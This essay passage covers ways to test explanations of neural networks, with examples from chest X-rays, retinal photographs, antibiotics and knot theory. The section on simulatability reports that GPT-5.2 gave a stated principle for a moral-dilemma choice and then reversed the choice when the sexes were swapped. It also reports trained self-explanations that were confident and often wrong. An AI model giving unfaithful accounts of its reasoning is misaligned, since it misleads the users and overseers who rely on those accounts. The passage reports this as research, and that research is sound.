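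Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the arrangement of the pixels, much as Welch and colleagues had done. They kept only the percentage of pixels at each grey level, the only information that shuffling preserves. Their best model used these percentages to distinguish Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

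That figure may overstate what the grey levels reveal about patients. It came from pooling a large public collection with images from three academic centres, and it is higher than the same kind of model reached on either the public collection (0.60) or the academic images (0.66). Training on more images may have helped, but the sources also differed in their proportion of Black patients. A model that could identify an image's source from its grey levels could have used that to improve its predictions of race.

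### Settings of the X-ray machine

Gichoya and colleagues had considered whether staff image patients differently by race. Their networks still worked when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital. They also tested the networks on photographs of X-rays, which replace part of the original imaging process. Performance fell but stayed above chance. They presumed that imaging procedures did not depend on race in two of their data sets.

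Lotter challenged that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). In two widely used public collections, Lotter found that how staff take and process the images influences race predictions, partly because of biases in the collections. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the patient's position as a major contributor. Hospital staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, while other patients stand with their chest against the detector. If racial groups differ in how often they are X-rayed in bed, the position gives a clue to race. Lotter also reduced an underdiagnosis bias by correcting for such technical differences.

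These settings can influence a network without fully explaining its predictions. Burns and colleagues took images from one model of machine, held the tube voltage and exposure fixed, and trained networks on the full images. The AUC was 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. A network may use the settings when they vary and other cues when they are fixed.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that compares two sets of X-rays, proposes differences in words and ranks them by how much better they match one set than the other. From its output, they conclude that models distinguish racial groups by confounders in image acquisition, not anatomy. The system's proposals are useful hypotheses, but comparing images cannot rule out anatomy, because it changes neither an image nor a model. On 57 pairs of image sets with a known difference, the system's top answer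 was right 47% of the time. It is also unlikely to name an anatomical cue that radiologists have no words for.

Sutariya and Petersen changed the images. They trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and then trained a small classifier to predict patients' race from the networks' internal features. The table gives the AUCs for images from a different hospital.

| Training and test images | Race | Diagnosis |
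|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |

Cropping made race harder to detect with little loss of diagnostic performance. But on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUC for race was 0.639 before cropping and 0.641 after. The cropped images evidently still contained cues to race, which may have carried over less well to the other hospital.

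These figures also don't show whether the networks used race in their diagnoses, since a classifier can detect information in a network that the network doesn't use. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks revealed about as much about race as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic training added little information about race.

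The answer may also differ between kinds of image. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not generalise. The experiments suggested that the race predictions relied on known confounders. For chest X-rays, the evidence so far supports several partial contributors, including the patient's position and the overall brightness of the image, but nobody has shown how much of the 0.98 they account for together.

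### Why edited images can mislead

An edit rarely changes only the feature it targets. When Gichoya and colleagues clipped bright pixels to remove bone, they could not check whether some bone remained visible, and the clipping also affected everything else that was bright. In the morphed electrocardiograms, the heart's axis changed along with the slur. Masking the area outside the lungs leaves a sharp outline, from which a network can still detect their size and shape. Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping partly because networks can use such artificial edges as new shortcuts.

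The other problem is that edited images may be unlike any in the training set. Training corrects a network's outputs only for the images in that set, so its output for a strange image can be almost arbitrary. An edit can create the eye from the earlier example, with narrow arteries and average veins, which is unlike any in the data. The network's score for that eye may tell us little about how the network scores real eyes, especially if it combines the two angles in a complicated way.

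When Gichoya and colleagues blurred the test X-rays, which removes fine detail, the AUC for predicting race fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. The drop is weak evidence that the information about race is mostly in the fine detail, because at least part of it probably came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on. Networks trained on images without fine detail kept performing well until the images were badly degraded, though the blur in the first experiment may have been stronger. Networks trained on images with only the fine detail left also did well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

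Researchers can catch many of these problems with a few checks. They can measure the other known features before and after the edit to see what else changed. If a generative model makes the edits, they can pass each image through it without editing anything and record how much the score shifts. They can also compare the effect of an edit with the effect of the same difference between real eyes. Suppose narrowing the angle by five degrees raises the "female" score by 0.30, but otherwise similar real eyes whose angles differ by five degrees differ in score by only 0.02. Then either the edit changed something besides the angle, or the network treats edited eyes differently from real ones.

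Retraining on the altered images removes the problem of unfamiliarity, but the result applies to a new network. The two methods therefore work best together. If the original network's score falls after an edit and a retrained network's score recovers, the original network probably used the feature, or the edit disrupted its predictions in some other way. The recovery shows that other features can replace what was lost. If neither network's score falls, the feature probably matters little, provided the edit removed it.

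### Testing chosen molecules

Chemists can go further than people who study eyes, because they can buy or make a molecule with the feature they want. Wong, Zheng and colleagues did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, published online December 2023). They measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on human cells and on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections. They trained neural networks to predict both effects from a molecule's atoms and bonds, and applied them to about 12 million other compounds.

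The team searched compounds with high predicted antibiotic activity and low predicted toxicity for a rationale, a part of the molecule that scores high by itself. At this point a rationale supported only a claim about the model. The team treated compounds that shared a rationale as a possible new class of antibiotics and predicted that such classes would contain active compounds. Of the 283 compounds they tested in the laboratory, those in classes defined by rationales were active more often than the rest. One class also worked against resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

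The networks had already selected these compounds for their high scores, so a high success rate might show only that the networks predict well. To credit the rationale, researchers need to compare compounds that have it with others that have equally high scores but lack it. Suppose half of the first group and a tenth of the second kill the bacteria. This difference would show that the rationale adds information beyond the prediction, unless the first group also had much higher scores, which alone might explain the difference.

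Even a fair comparison of this kind selects molecules that differ in many ways, so a stricter test of the mechanism would take one active compound, alter only the substructure, and measure the activity of both versions. Chemists would repeat this with several compounds, since the substructure may work only in combination with other parts of a molecule. As a control, they would also make a change of similar size to a different part of each compound. If that destroys the activity too, the effect is not specific to the substructure.

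### When nobody can change the world

No one can change the angle at which vessels leave the optic disc, and changing it would not change anyone's sex. Researchers can still test whether the network responds to the angle and whether the angle differs between men and women. For a feature that predicts disease, the same two kinds of evidence are enough to justify offering further tests to people with the feature, but not to justify treating the feature. Treatment helps only if the feature, or something else the treatment changes, contributes to the disease.

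Natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control changes the feature for some people and not for others, can provide some of the missing evidence. Ideally, the reasons for the change are unrelated to the outcome. Dieck and colleagues ran a natural experiment using photographs of people with Turner syndrome. It had a typical weakness, which is that the syndrome also changes other things about the body.

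For race in chest X-rays, a useful event would be a hospital replacing all its machines on a fixed date, because patients would not have chosen which machine they got. If the network and the mix of patients stayed much the same but the difference in scores between Black and White patients shrank, the old machines or the way staff used them probably contributed to that difference. Patients X-rayed both before and after the change would make the comparison stronger, because their anatomy would have changed little.

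Genes provide another kind of natural experiment, because children inherit their parents' variants largely at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one variant narrows the retinal arteries by 0.2 standard deviations and that its carriers have a stroke risk 0.6 percentage points higher than other people. If the variant affects strokes only through the width of the arteries, narrowing them by one standard deviation raises the risk by about 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 percentage points. That condition is hard to meet, because a variant that also raises blood pressure could produce the same figures even if the arteries in the eye had nothing to do with strokes. Researchers therefore usually look for several variants that act in different ways and check whether they give similar estimates.

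## Predicting where the model will fail

Several explanations of a network can survive for a long time because people devised them all by looking at predictions it got right. Suppose a network identifies sex correctly in 80% of ordinary retinal photographs. One explanation is that it relies on the vessel angle, and another is that it relies on the colour around the optic disc. Both were devised to account for the 80%, so if the network got 800 of another thousand ordinary photographs right, that would favour neither. But the two explanations imply different mistakes. If a woman has a typically female colour and a typically male angle, the network should misclassify her photograph under the first explanation and classify it correctly under the second.

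A predicted failure case is a kind of input on which an explanation implies, before any test, that the model will do badly. Researchers can often find such cases in an archive, without altering photographs or intervening on patients. The prediction must be specific to be a severe test, because networks do worse on almost any unusual input. The prediction that a model will do worse on diseased eyes, for example, would come true under most explanations.

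### Three kinds of failure case

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on an X-ray. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains as a documented shortcut in medical imaging, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the disease process. The table compares what a network would do if it relied on the drain with what it would do if it relied on the lung.

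| Kind of case | Example | Network relies on the drain | Network relies on the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent though the outcome occurs | Collapsed lung, no drain yet | Misses most of them | Detects them as usual |
| Feature present for an irrelevant reason | Drain to remove fluid, no collapse | Many false alarms | Few false alarms |
| Setting where feature and outcome come apart | Hospital that takes its X-rays before inserting drains | Little better than guessing | About as accurate as before |

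The first two kinds work best together. A network that does badly on unfamiliar images might label them all healthy. It would then miss collapsed lungs without drains, as predicted, but it would not raise the predicted false alarms on drains without a collapse. The placebo outcome in the electrocardiogram study was a related test, since the model was supposed to do badly on it.

If suitable cases are rare, researchers can make them. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that adds one disease to a normal chest X-ray. Given the edited X-rays, existing diagnostic models assigned higher probabilities to other diseases as well as the added one. The models may have learned that these diseases tend to occur together, although the edits may have added faint signs of the other diseases.

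### Forty photographs and two explanations

Suppose the network relies mainly on the vessel angle according to explanation A, and mainly on the colour around the disc according to explanation B. Researchers collect 40 photographs in which the angle is halfway between the male and female averages but the colour is as informative as usual. The network should be right only about 55% of the time if A is correct, with other features helping a little, and its usual 80% of the time if B is correct. These numbers are invented.

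The network gets 24 right. A implied about 22 and B about 32. The likelihood ratio measures how much better A accounts for the result:

(0.55<sup>24</sup> × 0.45<sup>16</sup>) / (0.80<sup>24</sup> × 0.20<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 54

The result is therefore about 54 times as probable under A as under B. Someone who had thought B ten times as likely as A before the test should now think A about five times as likely as B. Each mistake changes this ratio more than each right answer does, because a mistake multiplies it by 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, while a right answer divides it by only 0.80 / 0.55 = 1.45.

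Several things would weaken this evidence:

- If B's supporters had good reason to expect 70% instead of 80%, the ratio would be only 2 to 1. Both figures therefore need a derivation, for example from the network's accuracy on other photographs where one feature is uninformative.
- If the photographs show both eyes of 20 people, and the network always gives the same answer for both, there are really only 20 cases. The ratio falls to about 7.
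- If three of the 16 apparent mistakes turn out to be errors in the recorded sex, the network got 27 right and the ratio falls to about 1.5.
- If someone chose the 40 photographs after seeing the network's answers, the calculation no longer applies.

Blur might be a third explanation. If photographs with average angles happen to be blurrier, and blur reduces accuracy to 60%, blur explains the result slightly better than A does. The ratio compares only the explanations included in it. To test for blur, the researchers could add 40 equally blurry photographs with clearly male or female angles. If A is correct, the network should do well on those.

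### Lower accuracy in diseased eyes

A 2024 review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes a network that Korot and colleagues (2021) trained to predict sex from retinal photographs, using a tool that requires no programming. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from UK Biobank, the British research collection that also supplied its training data. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it correctly predicted sex for 85.4% of the 144 eyes without foveal disease and 69.4% of the 108 with it.

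The team had specialists grade the photographs for foveal disease so that they could compare the two groups, but they did not state beforehand what difference they expected. They wrote that the drop suggested the fovea may matter to the network's predictions. The review makes a stronger claim, that the region "was found to be a salient feature".

If they only noticed the drop afterwards, it is a good reason to propose that the network uses the fovea, but testing this idea requires new photographs. If they had predicted the drop, the result would have counted against explanations in which the fovea plays no part. The review suggests at least one such explanation, because it also describes a network by Munk and colleagues for which the informative features were in the optic disc.

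Even a successful prediction would not have ruled out that the network does worse on any diseased or badly photographed eye. It had learned from volunteers who were mostly healthy. Its accuracy was 77.0% on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists considered too poor to grade, compared with 86.5% on the rest, so poor image quality alone may lower its accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

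A better test would use eyes with equally severe disease away from the fovea. The foveal explanation implies an accuracy of around 85% in those eyes, while general unfamiliarity implies something closer to 69%. A hundred photographs would usually be enough to tell the two apart. The foveal explanation also implies that larger lesions should reduce accuracy more. Korot and colleagues counted even a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, as foveal disease. Much of the fovea may therefore have been intact in many of the 108 eyes.

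### Shortcuts that a failure prediction would have caught

Dozens of studies introduced networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a representative version and hundreds of slight variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The networks performed worse on new data sets. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, reported that the networks had relied on features specific to each data set, such as text markers and the patient's position.

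Anyone who believed that these networks detected infection in the lungs could have tested this before publishing, using X-rays of uninfected patients from the hospital that supplied the infected ones. A network that relies on the lungs should classify these patients as uninfected, but one that relies on the hospital's text markers should classify them as infected. The predicted results differ so much that a few dozen X-rays would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

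Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, each "detective" is a network that detects one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, the data contain that shortcut. This test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Researchers could therefore expect a network trained on COVIDx to do worse wherever images of infected and uninfected patients are equally sharp.

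Saliency maps are a poor substitute for these tests. *Mask of Truth* found that, in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, a network may rely on the correct region without using the correct feature there.

A 2024 study set out to produce absurd discoveries. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did this with moderate accuracy, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, and the accompanying saliency maps were spurious. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the team as saying the models had found no hidden truth about beans or beer, but that the predictions were not "mere chance". An ordinary test on held-out patients would therefore have seemed to confirm the absurd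 discoveries.

The networks relied on confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. Recognising the site is enough to beat guessing if patients at different sites have different habits. Suppose 70% of the patients at one site drink beer and 40% at another of the same size. A network that recognises only the site would be right 65% of the time if it predicted "drinks" for everyone at the first and "abstains" for everyone at the second. Its AUC within either site would be 0.5.

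The failure case is therefore a group of drinkers and abstainers from one centre, X-rayed on the same equipment. The drinkers and abstainers should have the same mix of ages, sexes and weights, because the network could otherwise use real differences between knees to predict who drinks. The researchers should run the existing network on this group without retraining it. When the Dartmouth team tried to stop networks from using one shortcut, the networks learned others, so a retrained network might pass the test by using a cue that nobody thought to balance.

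### Predicting the output from the explanation

If an explanation describes a model correctly, people who read it should be able to predict what the model will do, including its mistakes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, an observer receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. The observers can be people or language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both kinds of observer.

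Most recent tests concern language models that explain their own answers, but the method also works for explanations that researchers write. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, mostly about people described by a list of facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two facts, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

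normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about their behaviour. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

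*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less benefit when models explained unusual behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts. The original models' explanations did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Explanations may therefore be least useful for the behaviour people most need to predict, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

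An observer can also score well by ignoring the explanation and doing the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, balanced their test so that the model being explained was wrong on half the inputs. An observer that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the model 50% of the time. Language models that received only a description of the task matched it more than 70% of the time on several data sets, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually raised the match rate only a little.

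With the class names hidden, the highest score went to a dummy explanation that revealed which class was which but contained no information about the model. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy for comparison and testing more of the inputs the model gets wrong.

The test should be cleaner with superhuman predictors, because people who can't tell a man's retina from a woman's can't predict the network's answer by working out the correct one themselves. In the Vancouver study, participants learned the retinal features and then guessed the patient's sex. In a new version, they could instead predict the network's answers on a set of photographs, half of which it had got wrong. Someone who gave every patient's true sex would score only 50%, so a higher score would mean that the participants were anticipating some of the network's mistakes.

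### A conjecture about knots

A failed prediction can also lead to a better explanation. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop is deformed. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, σ, which is a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the two kinds were connected. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they trained a network to predict the signature from a large set of geometric invariants.

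The network succeeded, so the team calculated how sensitive its output was to each input. Three inputs stood out, and a second network that received only those three was almost as accurate. All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = the real part of λ / μ

Here λ and μ are complex numbers that give the length and direction of two loops on this surface, one running along the knot and the other around it. The slope was close to 2σ. A hyperbolic knot is one whose surrounding space has a particular kind of curved geometry. The team conjectured that, for every such knot, 2σ and the slope differ by less than a constant times the volume of the surrounding space, plus another constant.

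The conjecture was false, although several large data sets supported it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to construct counterexamples. Adding *q* full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9*q* and 2σ by about −8*q*, so the difference grows by about *q*. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists one adds, so the difference eventually exceeds any bound of the conjectured form. The data sets did not reveal this, probably because such heavily twisted knots are rare among random ones.

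The team then proved a corrected theorem:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r<sup>3</sup>

Here c is a constant and r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such a path, and the theorem then allows a larger difference.

The counterexamples also showed what was missing from the original conjecture. Twisting two strands instead of three changes both the slope and 2σ by about −4*q*, so their difference stays bounded. The conjectured bound fails because of short paths that the knot links an odd number of times. In a second theorem, the team added a correction for those paths and proved a bound proportional to the volume for every hyperbolic knot. The counterexamples concerned the knots themselves, so none of this tested what the network relied on, but mathematicians now had a proved connection instead of only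 a correlation.

### Patching an explanation after it fails

It is always logically possible to rescue an explanation from a failed prediction by adding an exception, so a critic might object that failures settle nothing. After the test on 40 photographs, supporters of B could say that the network reads colour only in photographs from new cameras, and that most of the 40 came from old ones. This exception fits the 40 photographs, but supporters devised it to explain those results, so they need other photographs to test it.

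The patched explanation implies that the network will still be right 80% of the time on photographs from new cameras when the angle is uninformative, while A still implies 55%. If the network gets 16 of 20 such photographs right, the result favours the patched explanation by about 16 to 1, while 11 right would favour A by about 24 to 1.

Some revisions only make a claim harder to refute. Davies and colleagues had also conjectured that a knot's signature has the same sign as the real part of μ when the signature is large compared with the square root of the volume. After a knot with two twisted regions refuted this, they conjectured instead that the probability of the signs agreeing approaches 1 as the number of crossings grows. This may well be true, but no single knot can refute it. The correction for odd linking was better because it identified which knots had caused the failure and implied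 that knots with even linking would not.

Patching an explanation with exceptions can also hide how little it still covers. If someone said that Korot and colleagues' network worked as described except in eyes with foveal disease, the explanation would apply to only 144 of the 252 Moorfields photographs, or 57%. Researchers should therefore count the exempted cases when they report how much they have explained, and publish the failed explanation alongside its replacement.
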